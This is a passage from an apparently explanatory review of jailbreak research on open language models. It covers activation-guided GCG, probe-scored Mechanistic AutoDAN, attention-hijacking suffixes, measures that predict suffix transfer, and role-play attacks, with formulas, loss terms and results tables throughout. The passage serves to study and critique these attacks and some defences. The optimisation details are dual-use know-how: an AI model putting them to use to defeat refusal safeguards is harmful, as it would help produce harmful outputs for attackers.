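Cakar and colleagues optimised one suffix with each loss on Llama 2 7B Chat and tested each on new harmful requests. They measured success with a phrase test, which accepted any answer without a listed refusal phrase, and with Llama Guard and HarmBench's judge, which assessed whether the answer was harmful.

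| Method | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench's judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Single-site loss | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Single-site loss without the square | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| All-site loss | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direction removed from the model | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The all-site suffix nearly matches direct removal on the phrase test, but HarmBench's judge counted it as successful on only 1% of requests, compared with 62% for direct removal. At least 90% of the answers to the all-site suffix therefore contained no listed refusal phrase but were not judged harmful. The phrase test also counted 39% of answers as successes when there was no attack, so even a useless suffix could have scored well on it.

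Judges make mistakes, but two judges found that the suffixes rarely produced harmful answers and that directly removing the refusal direction produced many. Judges that were simply too strict would have rejected the answers from direct removal as well.

Ordinary GCG showed the same gap, scoring 76% on the phrase test and 0% with both judges, so the gap doesn't show that the internal objective is worse than GCG's. The activation-based losses in the table did slightly better than GCG on every measure, but a few percentage points under the judges represent only a handful of answers. The success of directly removing the refusal direction also shows that it matters in this model.

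The search ran for only 200 steps, on an old model that had resisted many attacks. HarmBench's results for the same model, which Arditi and colleagues reproduce, include a 20% success rate for a version of GCG that uses one suffix for many requests. GCG's 0% in this experiment is therefore probably due to a weak search, and a longer search might also have helped the activation-based losses.

The judges' scores also don't support preferring the all-site loss. It beat the single-site loss by 9% to 6% according to Llama Guard but lost by 1% to 4% according to HarmBench's judge. Cakar and colleagues take the all-site loss's higher score as a sign that refusal is spread across the model's layers and tokens, but that score comes from the phrase test. They also acknowledge that the all-site loss may have scored higher because its additional readings give the search more information.

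Even direct removal gives inconsistent results across studies. Its success rate on Llama 2 7B, as measured by HarmBench's judge, was 62% here, 0% in Piras and colleagues' tests, and either 22.6% or 79.9% in Arditi and colleagues', depending on the system prompt. Piras and colleagues say they could not reproduce the 22.6%.

### Why a low refusal reading can leave a harmless answer

The suffixes may not have lowered the reading enough to stop the model from refusing, and the phrase list may have missed those refusals because of their wording. To check this, a tester would compare each suffix's final reading with the readings for harmless requests and have people sort the answers into refusals, nonsense and compliance.

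Some answers may also have been incoherent. In another experiment, Cakar and colleagues attacked the Gemma 3 models with a faster version of GCG that still aims at an opening phrase. On the smallest model, every answer passed the phrase test, but the model had become incoherent.

A suffix might also lower the reading by obscuring the request. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises research that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. The harmfulness direction appears at the tokens of the request, and the refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests may mix the two. If a suffix obscures the forbidden pancake request so much that the cooking assistant no longer detects it, the reading falls because there is nothing to refuse, but the assistant gives a harmless answer about something else.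 Universal GCG suffixes have led Qwen2.5 models to answer unrelated questions. Removing the direction directly avoids this problem because it leaves the request intact.

A model that has stopped refusing may still be unable to do what the attacker wants. Young cites a test in which removing one direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

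## Using a probe to score candidate prompts (Mechanistic AutoDAN)

Activation-Guided GCG tested an internal objective with a short gradient search, so its poor results may be due to the search as much as the objective. Collu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by changing how AutoDAN, a search that needs no gradients, scores candidate prompts. Ordinary AutoDAN ranks prompts by the likelihood of a fixed opening phrase, while the new version, Mechanistic AutoDAN, uses a probe's prediction of refusal.

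### How AutoDAN breeds prompts

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, used a genetic algorithm, which treats prompts as a population and breeds the best ones. The search starts from a handwritten jailbreak prompt, which a language model rewrites in several ways. The program scores every version and carries the best few into the next round unchanged. To fill the remaining places, it picks prompt i as a parent with probability

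P_i = e^{S_i} / Σ_j e^{S_j},

where S_i is the prompt's score. Three prompts with scores of −1, −2 and −3 would have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The parents swap sentences with each other, and a language model rewords some of the results. Another step works on single words. It gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, then puts high-scoring words in place of their near-synonyms in other prompts.

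AutoDAN's score is GCG's loss with the sign reversed, so both methods use the same proxy. AutoDAN needs the probabilities of particular tokens as well as the finished text, so *CRaFT* (2026), which still uses it as a baseline, describes it more accurately as a grey-box attack. Collu and colleagues call it black-box.

On Llama 2 7B Chat without a system prompt, AutoDAN succeeded on 60.8% of requests, as judged by a phrase list, compared with 45.4% for GCG and 2.3% for the handwritten prompt alone. Much of this success depended on how the search produced its candidates. A basic version succeeded on 41.5% of requests when it started from the handwritten jailbreak and 27.3% when it started from a plain instruction to answer every question. Having a language model reword the prompts, instead of swapping synonyms, raised the success rate from 41.5% to 56.2%.

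### Replacing the score

AutoDAN's usual score requires a run through all of the model's layers, also called blocks. Mechanistic AutoDAN stops after block l and reads the activation h at the last token of the prompt. A linear probe turns this activation into a probability of refusal, and the score of prompt p is that probability with a minus sign:

F(p) = −σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the probe's weight vector, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), as in IHO's loss. The team also tried a small neural network as the probe.

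Suppose the cooking assistant has 20 blocks and the program runs only the first five. One prompt gives the activation (2, −1, 4). With w = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and b = −3, the weighted sum is 4.4 − 3 = 1.4, and the predicted probability of refusal is 80%. A rewording gives the activation (1, −1, 3), for a sum of 0 and a probability of 50%. The program ranks the rewording higher without generating any of the assistant's reply.

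The target model then writes full answers to the top-ranked prompts, and GPT-5-mini judges whether any answer is a jailbreak. Its judgements matched a person's on 98 of 100 sampled answers. If it finds a jailbreak, the search ends. Otherwise the program breeds a new population from the top-ranked prompts. The probe is therefore used only to choose which prompts get a full answer, while a behavioural test still determines when the search stops and whether it succeeded.

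### Training the probe

Collu and colleagues collected harmful requests from five public datasets and harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. They removed harmful requests that an aligned model did not refuse. A probe could still have told the two groups apart by their style, so they used a language model to rewrite harmful requests in the style of harmless ones, and vice versa. This left 4,982 requests labelled refusable and 5,000 labelled compliant. They grouped similar requests before splitting the data so that near-copies wouldn't appear in both the training and test sets.

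The researchers trained a separate probe at every block of three open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3Guard 4B and Qwen3.6 27B. Even the probes at the first block classified 88% to 91% of test requests correctly. The best probe in the first half of each model reached 99.2% to 99.5%.

The test requests came from the same sources as the training requests, and none had a jailbreak around it. The requests that the team later used in its attacks were probably also in the probe's data. They came from AutoDAN's benchmark, for which Liu and colleagues had used the 520 requests of AdvBench, and Collu and colleagues put the same number into the probe's data.

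### Success and time on the largest model

The most informative results are for Qwen3.6 27B, which never complied with the handwritten template and no search. Each row below covers 100 requests. Search time is the average time per round for producing and scoring candidates. Total time also includes writing and judging the full answers.

| Score | Probe accuracy | Success rate | Search time per round | Total time per request |
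|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the opening (AutoDAN) | None | 89% | 17.44 s | 868 s |
| Block 1, linear probe | 88.2% | 32% | 1.47 s | 1,176 s |
| Block 1, neural probe | 88.4% | 28% | 1.47 s | 1,152 s |
| Block 10, linear probe | 96.7% | 82% | 4.79 s | 754 s |
| Block 10, neural probe | 98.3% | 79% | 4.33 s | 770 s |
| Block 29, neural probe | 99.5% | 82% | 7.05 s | 837 s |
| Block 32, linear probe | 99.5% | 73% | 8.18 s | 1,000 s |

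These times come from the paper's appendix. The main results table gives 7.05 seconds for the neural probe at block 10, the same as for block 29. The appendix's 4.33 seconds is more plausible because running 10 blocks should take less time than running 29. It also fits the total times better. Dividing each total by the average number of rounds and subtracting the search time leaves 26 to 28 seconds per round in every row if this search took 4.33 seconds, but only 25 seconds in this row if it took 7.05. The paper's statement that block 10 reduces search time by 60% to 72% is based on 7.05 seconds. With 4.33 seconds, the reduction is 73% to 75%.

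The time saved on the whole attack is much smaller. An average round of ordinary AutoDAN took about 44 seconds, of which the search took 17. Most of the other 27 seconds must have gone on writing and judging answers, which the probe doesn't speed up. Even scoring that took no time could therefore shorten a round by only about 39%. The linear probe at block 10 shortened it by 27%, but the attack then needed 23.3 rounds on average instead of 19.6, so total time fell by only 13%. Times also varied so much between requests that Collu and colleagues don't consider the difference statistically significant.

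The probe-guided attack also succeeded less often, so a fairer measure is the total time spent on all requests, including failures, divided by the number of successes. By this measure, the probe saved little or no time. Ordinary AutoDAN took 975 seconds per success, compared with 920 for the linear probe at block 10 and 975 for the neural one.

The drop in success rate is also uncertain, because with 100 requests, chance alone could produce a drop from 89% to 82%. The drop to 79% is harder to attribute to chance, and the drop to about 30% at block 1 is far too large to be due to chance.

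### Reversing the score

The probes appeared to perform even better on the two smaller models. Ordinary AutoDAN succeeded on every request to Llama 3.2 3B and on 87% of requests to Qwen3Guard 4B. Probe-guided searches succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests to Llama and 82% to 96% of requests to Qwen3Guard, and each round took roughly half as long. These results do not necessarily show that the probe's scores were what made the searches succeed.

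Collu and colleagues then reversed the score, so the search kept the prompts the probe rated *most* likely to be refused. If the attack had worked because of the probe's predictions, this change should have made it fail.

| Model and probe | Success rate, normal score | Success rate, reversed score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, block 1, linear | 96% | 96% |
| Llama, block 1, neural | 96% | 95% |
| Llama, block 10, linear | 96% | 96% |
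| Llama, block 11, neural | 94% | 96% |
| Llama, block 14, linear | 92% | 99% |
| Llama, block 14, neural | 95% | 90% |
| Qwen3Guard, block 1, linear | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen3Guard, block 1, neural | 96% | 89% |
| Qwen3Guard, block 17, linear | 87% | 89% |
| Qwen3Guard, block 17, neural | 82% | 89% |

Averaged over the ten rows, the success rate was 92.7% with the normal score and 93.1% with the reversed one. The paper says the differences on Llama are at most 5 percentage points, but the linear probe at block 14 did 7 points better with the score reversed. Gaps of a few points probably mean little, since the main table gives 96% for one probe on Llama and the appendix gives 99% for the same probe.

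The probe's scores therefore did not drive the search's success on these models. The search still helped, since the handwritten template alone succeeded on only 34% of requests to Llama and 4% to Qwen3Guard. Collu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to synonym substitution and the genetic search procedure. Repeated tries must also have helped, because the search could run for about 80 rounds, the target wrote new answers in each round, and one success was enough. If every answer from Qwen3Guard had an independent 4% chance of being a jailbreak, 80 answers would include at least one jailbreak 96% of the time. A search can therefore do well even with a useless score, much as repeated sampling without training did in the AutoInject experiments on GPT-4.1-nano.

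The test reports only success rates, which were already close to the maximum, so a good score could still have shortened the search without changing them. The number of rounds before a success would be a more sensitive measure. The team also didn't reverse AutoDAN's own score, the likelihood of the opening phrase. On these two models, that score may have been as irrelevant to the search as the probe.

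### Does the probe guide the search on a harder target?

The paper reports no reversed-score test for Qwen3.6 27B, the one model on which the probe might have mattered. However, success on that model was about 30% with the block 1 probe and about 80% with the block 10 probe. The procedure was otherwise the same, so the choice of which prompts to keep clearly affected the outcome.

That difference doesn't show how much the block-10 probe helped, because we don't know how often the search would succeed if it kept prompts at random. If it would succeed 30% of the time, the block-1 probe is useless and the block-10 probe is very valuable. If it would succeed 75% of the time, the block-10 probe adds almost nothing and the block-1 probe steers the search in the wrong direction. Running the 27B model with random and reversed scores would settle the question.

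Collu and colleagues conclude that probe guidance becomes more useful as models get larger. Their evidence for this comes from one large model, which they ran with a population four to eight times as large as those used for the other models. That model also differed from the others in how hard it was to jailbreak, and this difficulty may matter more than its size.

An older experiment supports that reading. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, had already put a probe inside AutoDAN's genetic search. Their method, SCAV, looks for an added prompt s that minimises

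P(malicious | h_s) × ‖h_s − h‖,

where h is the last-layer activation for the request alone and h_s the activation with the added prompt. The first factor is the probe's estimate that the model regards the input as malicious. The second penalises large changes to the activation, which could lead to poor answers. A prompt with an estimate of 0.2 and a distance of 5 would score 1.0 and beat one with an estimate of 0.05 and a distance of 30, which would score 1.5.

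On Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-4 judged SCAV's answers useful for 44% of 50 AdvBench requests, compared with 14% for ordinary AutoDAN. On 50 requests from StrongREJECT's collection, the rates were 40% and 10%. AutoDAN's usual score was working badly here, which left room for another score to help. The experiment doesn't separate the probe's effect from that of the distance penalty, but it shows that an internal score can raise success within AutoDAN's search. Mechanistic AutoDAN did not raise success on the 27B model. Because SCAV reads the last layer, it can't save time by stopping at an earlier one.

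### Why 99% accuracy did not find the best layer

Collu and colleagues first chose blocks by the accuracy of their probes. On the 27B model, they chose block 32 for the linear probe, which gave a success rate of 73%. The less accurate linear probe at block 10 gave 82% and was faster. For the neural probes, the more accurate block did slightly better, with 82% at block 29 and 79% at block 10. Probe accuracy was useful for ruling out block 1, but it was little help in choosing among the later blocks.

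One reason is that the accuracies were so close together. From block 16 onwards, every linear probe on the 27B model scored above 98%. The test set had about 1,500 requests, so 99.5% accuracy corresponds to seven mistakes, and a handful of requests could change the ranking of the probes.

A more basic reason is that accuracy measures whether a probe can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but every candidate in the search contains a harmful request. The search needs to know which of several similar prompts the model is least likely to refuse. Suppose three rewordings of a pancake request have different chances of refusal, and two probes predict them:

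| Rewording | Actual chance of refusal | Probe X | Probe Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| B | 80% | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| C | 40% | 0.99 | 0.45 |

All three are forbidden requests, so they are labelled "refusable". Probe X classifies them all correctly but ranks them in exactly the wrong order. Only Probe Y would lead the search to C, even though it misclassifies C.

The probe also has to score long jailbreak prompts, although it was trained on plain requests. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows that probes can do much worse when the test data differ from the training data. Its probes were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but when they were trained on one set of harmful requests and tested on AdvBench, they recognised at most 43% of its requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, probes at the first, middle and last layers had similar scores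 on data like their training data (97.9%, 99.6% and 99.5%), but recognised 23%, 32% and 42% of AdvBench requests.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to the probes' reliance on wording. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. When the team replaced the harmful content of requests with something harmless, such as bread in place of a bomb, but kept the sentence structure, the probes still classified most of them as malicious. Collu and colleagues' rewriting step guards against this shortcut, but they didn't test their probes on unfamiliar data.

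A probe that detects harm reliably may not predict refusal. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* reports that probes can identify harmful prompts with up to 99% accuracy even when the model complies. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A probe's depth in the model can matter for a similar reason. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* finds that an early pattern of activations linked to refusal often persists when an attack such as GCG has suppressed the signal at the end.

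A probe trained on the results of actual jailbreak attempts would be closer to what a search needs, but jailbreak success is much harder to predict. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) collected 10,800 attempts made with 35 attack methods and trained probes to predict which had succeeded. Compared with 50% for guessing, accuracy was somewhat above 80% on three models, including Llama 3.2 3B, and at least 70% on two others. On attack methods missing from the training data, average accuracy was usually below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. A genetic search keeps producing new kinds of prompts, so a probe used to score them could also become less accurate.

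### Transfer to other models

Collu and colleagues also tested the prompts optimised on each model on the other two models. The table gives the share of requests on which the transferred prompts succeeded.

| Optimised on | Tested on | AutoDAN | Block 1 probes | Block 10 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 32% and 43% | 74% and 72% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Qwen3Guard 4B | 27% | 5% and 4% | 50% and 49% |
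| Qwen3Guard 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 48% and 41% | 81% and 76% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Qwen3.6 27B | 15% | 10% and 19% | 36% and 36% |

The probe's best results were on transfer to other models. Prompts found with block 10 of the 27B model transferred better than AutoDAN's, although they succeeded less often than AutoDAN's on the 27B model. AutoDAN's prompts may transfer less well because its score rewards a particular opening phrase. Requiring exact words also appears to hurt GCG's transfer. Collu and colleagues suggest that earlier activations capture features of refusal that are less specific to one model.

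The pattern doesn't hold when Llama is the source. Prompts found with its block-1 probes transferred best, with success rates of 24% and 30% on the 27B model, compared with 15% for AutoDAN. The linear probe at block 10 reached 10%. The team tested six to eight probes per source model against a single version of AutoDAN, which makes it more likely that some probe would beat AutoDAN by chance. They also didn't measure how well prompts found with a reversed score transfer, so the improvement from the smaller models can't be attributed to the probe's predictions.

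### What the cheaper score requires

A probe trained on one model can't be reused on another. It has one weight for each number in a particular layer's activations, and another model may have more or fewer numbers there. Even if the lengths match, the fifth number in one model has no fixed relation to the fifth number in another, because each model develops its own internal representation in training. An attacker can reuse the requests used to train the probe, but has to run them through the new model, record its activations and fit new probes. The labels may need checking too, since models differ in what they refuse. Scoring candidates by the likelihood of an opening phrase requires none of this preparation.

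Choosing the layer can take more time than the probe saves. At the average times reported, attacking 100 requests on the 27B model would take about 24 hours with ordinary AutoDAN, 21 hours with the linear probe at block 10 and 28 hours with the one at block 32. The probe was more accurate at block 32, and only running the attack showed that block 10 was better. Trying block 32 on all 100 requests would take as much time as block 10 saves on about 900. A tester could try each block on a smaller sample first, but the sample would have to be large enough to tell an 82% success rate from 73%.

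Scoring with a probe makes most sense for a tester who already has the weights, plans to attack the same hard-to-jailbreak model many times and spends much of each round on scoring. On Llama 3.2 3B, the search took only 0.69 of about 5.5 seconds per round, and every probe-guided attack had a longer average total time than ordinary AutoDAN. On the 27B model, the probe made scoring three to four times as fast, but it required about 10,000 labelled requests, access to activations and a search for the right layer, and the success rate was 7 to 10 points lower.

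## What suffixes found from outputs alone do inside the model

GCG optimises a suffix to make a chosen opening phrase more likely in the model's response, without targeting any particular activation. Arditi and colleagues nevertheless found that GCG suffixes suppress the refusal direction. Later studies traced how the suffixes do this and tested whether an attacker could exploit the mechanism directly.

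### Blocking the path from the suffix

The chat template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's request and the suffix to mark where the model's answer should begin. Refusal depends partly on these tokens. In an experiment from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, leaving them out cut Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested whether GCG suffixes work through the template tokens. They collected about 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B from 300 GCG runs, including some from intermediate steps, and tried them on 741 harmful requests. GCG had optimised each suffix for a single request, but most worked on more than 2% of the requests and the strongest on 20% to 60%. They call the share of requests a suffix works on its universality.

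A token can receive information from earlier tokens only through attention, the part of each layer that mixes information between positions, so researchers can block a path by setting the attention between two groups of tokens to zero. Ben-Tov and colleagues did this for 1,000 successful jailbreaks. When they blocked only the path from the suffix to the template tokens, nearly every attack failed, even though the template tokens still received the request and the words of the answer could still draw on the suffix. Blocking the suffix's paths to other tokens stopped attacks only occasionally.

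The suffixes do more than produce the opening that GCG's loss rewards, which starts with "Sure". Blocking the path might stop attacks merely by removing that opening, so the team tested the block while forcing the model to begin with it. When they forced only the word "Sure", the block still stopped nearly every attack. When they forced the whole target phrase, it still stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes.

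The team also ran the test in reverse, replacing the attention outputs at a failed attack's template tokens with those from a successful attack on the same request. This made the jailbreak succeed in most of 300 pairs. These outputs carry information from the whole prompt, so the replacement isolates the suffix's effect less cleanly than blocking does. But both tests changed the model's behaviour by intervening on its internal computation, with the prompt unchanged.

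### How much of the signal comes from the suffix

To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues measure how much each part of the prompt contributes to the last template token. Let y be the attention output there in one layer, and y_T the part of it that comes from a group of tokens T. The *dominance* of T is

D_T = (y_T · y) / (y · y),

and the dominance scores of all the parts add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 0) in the cooking assistant, the pancake request (0, 1) and the rest of the prompt (1, 1). The total is (4, 2), so y · y = 20. The suffix's dominance is 12/20 = 60%, the request's is 2/20 = 10% and the rest's is 6/20 = 30%.

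On 30 harmful requests, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes of similar length, including random words, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks. The request contributed very little. The team calls this pattern "hijacking". Hijacking would explain why the refusal reading falls, since the tokens just before the answer receive little information about the request.

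More universal suffixes also tended to be more dominant. In the layers where the relationship was strongest, the rank correlation was 0.55 across 350 suffixes on Gemma 2 and 0.62 across 100 on Qwen2.5 1.5B. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank, and the team deliberately sampled suffixes that varied widely in universality, which tends to raise a correlation. The relationship also appeared when the team measured dominance only on prompts the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of successful attacks.

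Such a correlation can't show that dominance makes a suffix universal. The team came closer to showing this by taking the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the template tokens and reducing them to a tenth of their strength. On test sets where 60% of the attacks had originally worked, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on two tests of general usefulness fell by at most about 2 percentage points. However, the suffixes came from searches against the undefended models, and a search against the defended ones might find suffixes that work another way.

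### Predicting which suffixes transfer

Dominance measures where the information at a token comes from. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, instead measured how a suffix moves the activation relative to the refusal direction. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four open models, then tested every suffix on the 99 requests it was not optimised for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

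They describe each combination with three numbers. The first is the refusal reading of the request alone. The second is the *suffix push*, how far the suffix lowers that reading. The third is the *orthogonal shift*, the size of the change that remains after removing the movement along the refusal direction.

Suppose a pancake request gives the cooking assistant the activation (2, −1, 4), and adding a suffix changes it to (1, 1, 1). If the refusal direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the reading falls from 4.4 to 1.4, so the push is 3. The full change in the activation is (−1, 2, −3). Subtracting the part along the refusal direction, −3 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (−1.8, 0, −2.4), leaves (0.8, 2, −0.6). The orthogonal shift is the length of this remainder, √5 ≈ 2.2.

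Ball and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with all three numbers and their interactions. The table converts their main results into odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each entry is the factor by which the odds change when one number rises by a standard deviation and the other two stay at their averages.

| Model | Larger push | Larger orthogonal shift | Higher initial reading |
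|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 21 | 1.3 | 0.28 |
| Vicuna 13B | 32 | 0.46 | 0.008 |
| Llama 2 7B | 37 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.84 (not significant) |

A larger push raised the odds of success on every model. On Llama 2, a suffix with a 1% chance of success would have about a 27% chance if its push were one standard deviation larger. The orthogonal shift by itself was associated with more success on all four models, but once the regression included the other two measures, it was associated with less success on Vicuna and Llama 2. Suffixes that move an activation a long way tend to move it in several directions at once, so the shift may have been associated with success mainly because it accompanied a push.

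The three numbers accounted for between 19% (Llama 3.2) and 69% (Qwen2.5) of the variation in success, depending on the model. The similarity between a suffix's original request and the new one accounted for less than 5% on every model. These figures measure how well the regression fits the data used to build it, not how accurately it would pick out successful suffixes from a new search.

The evidence on transfer between models is more limited. For suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2 and tested on Qwen2.5, a larger push was again associated with higher odds of success, by a factor of 3.8. For suffixes optimised on Qwen2.5 and tested on Llama 3.2, so few worked that none of the three numbers had a significant effect.

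The push is also measured just before the model answers, so a low refusal reading might help cause compliance or might only be an early sign of it. To test causation, the team had a language model reword requests and checked whether versions with a higher refusal reading were harder to attack. They were, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 on Qwen2.5 and −0.18 on Llama 3.2). Some rewordings also presented the request as hypothetical, which could change the model's response for other reasons.

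### Which concepts the suffixes shift

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) looked for changes along many more directions. They had language models write matched stories for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, such as admitting an error and hiding it. For each pair, the direction is the difference between a model's average activations on the two sets of stories.

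The team then ran a faster version of GCG against three open models and compared each model's average activation before the answer with and without the suffix. On Qwen3 8B, some of the largest shifts were towards complying with hypothetical framings and requests written in cipher. On Llama 3.1 8B, some were towards gaming a preference model and pursuing a proxy goal, and on Gemma 2 9B, some were towards disclosing secrets in role-play.

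These labels are easy to over-interpret. A gibberish suffix can move activations in the directions for hypothetical framing or ciphers without containing either. Related concepts have similar directions, and Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a strong reading for one concept may come from a related one. Llama's ten largest shifts also include one from inclusive to exclusive design and one from guilt to innocence. Many of the listed concepts involve refusing or complying, so a single move away from refusal could produce much of the list. Some of the shift may also come from adding any text at all, because the comparison was with the request alone, not the request plus an ordinary suffix.

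The size of a shift also poorly predicted whether the attack worked. On the AdvBench requests, the largest shift in cosine similarity was about 0.15 for both Llama and Gemma, but the attack succeeded on 38% of requests to Llama and 10% of requests to Gemma.

Steering gives stronger evidence than these readings. Before the model answered, the team pushed the activation at one layer back along each of the five directions with the largest shifts. They compared the results with those from pushes of the same size in random directions. The table gives average harmfulness on AdvBench, scored by StrongREJECT from 0 to 1.

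| Model | Suffix only | Pushed back along concept directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

The effect was large on Qwen, moderate on Llama and nearly absent on Gemma, where there was little harm to reduce. On 100 harmless prompts, the same intervention caused almost no refusals. So on at least two of the models, the shifted directions influence whether the attack works. The experiment doesn't show that the shift alone would produce a jailbreak, because every harmful prompt already had a suffix.

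### Adding an internal term to GCG's loss

An output-based search can find an internal weakness that its loss does not explicitly target. GCG, for example, found suffixes that dominate the template tokens and suppress refusal. After researchers identified this mechanism, two teams tried to improve the attack by rewarding the mechanism during the search. They kept the target phrase and added an internal term to the loss, whereas Activation-Guided GCG had replaced the phrase with an internal objective.

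Ben-Tov and colleagues used the total attention A from the template tokens to the suffix, summed over most of the model's layers. Written as a quantity to minimise, their hybrid loss is

L_hybrid = L_GCG − λA,

where λ sets how much the internal term counts. The program already computes the attention when it runs the model, so the extra term adds no computing cost.

For each model, the team used each loss to optimise suffixes for ten single requests, and repeated this with three random seeds. They also ran the usual method for finding universal suffixes, which optimises one suffix for all ten requests at once and takes as much compute as ten single-request searches. The last two columns show how many of the three repetitions produced at least one single-request suffix that beat the ten-request suffix.

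| Model | Average universality, GCG | Average universality, hybrid | Beat ten-request GCG, ordinary loss | Beat ten-request GCG, hybrid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2% | 20.9% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% | 9.5% | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The hybrid loss nearly doubled average universality on Gemma 2 and multiplied it by about 4.5 on Llama 3.1, though from a very low base. The gain on Qwen2.5 was about as large as the reported margins of error. The last two columns favour single-request searches, because these produce ten suffixes and only one has to win. On Gemma 2, only 6% of the hybrid suffixes beat the ten-request suffix, and an attacker would still have to identify them.

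These gains don't necessarily require an internal objective. The team also started ordinary GCG from a handwritten jailbreak suffix instead of a row of exclamation marks, and this mostly gave similar improvements in universality. The handwritten suffix already had fairly high dominance, so the internal analysis helps explain why it is a good starting point, but an attacker could use one without measuring attention.

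Ball and colleagues got smaller absolute gains on Llama 3.2 1B. Rewarding a larger push raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% of 40,000 combinations of suffix and request. Rewarding a larger orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7% of 2,000 combinations, or from 29 successes to 53. These results are from the best of six weights tried for each term, and the heaviest weights did worse than ordinary GCG. The counts include the request each suffix was optimised on, so part of the gain may not be transfer. Both experiments changed the objective and then measured success, so they give better evidence than the regressions do that the internal quantities matter. They also show that adding a strong predictor of success to the loss can improve the attack only slightly.

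### Readable prompts may work differently

All the GCG results above come from open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The suffixes are mostly gibberish added after an unchanged request. Attacker models like those in PAIR and TAP may instead reword the request or build a story around it, so there may be no separate suffix whose dominance a researcher could measure. Even the handwritten jailbreak suffixes in Ben-Tov and colleagues' comparison were less dominant than GCG's.

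Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote four readable prompts that put a harmful request inside a role-play. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and compared the model's activations for the two, first at the request and then at the tokens that introduce the answer.

In the later layers of three open models, 75% to 80% of the original difference between harmful and harmless requests remained at the request itself during role-play. At the start of the answer, only 9% to 14% remained when the model stopped refusing, compared with 26% to 30% when it still refused. Adding the missing difference back restored refusal, in some settings on every request, but the team had calculated that difference from the same requests. Role-play resembles GCG in one respect, since both attacks weaken a signal just before the answer begins.

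The routes to that point may still differ. On Llama 3.1 8B, Chowdhury and colleagues found that a role-play prompt's scenario and its answer instructions worked through different components. Replacing the outputs of three attention heads with those from a prompt without the scenario cut harmful compliance by 56 percentage points. For the answer instructions, the most effective replacement, in a component that processes each token separately without attention, cut harmful compliance by 33 points. A defence that only weakens strong attention links might therefore miss part of what makes a role-play prompt work.
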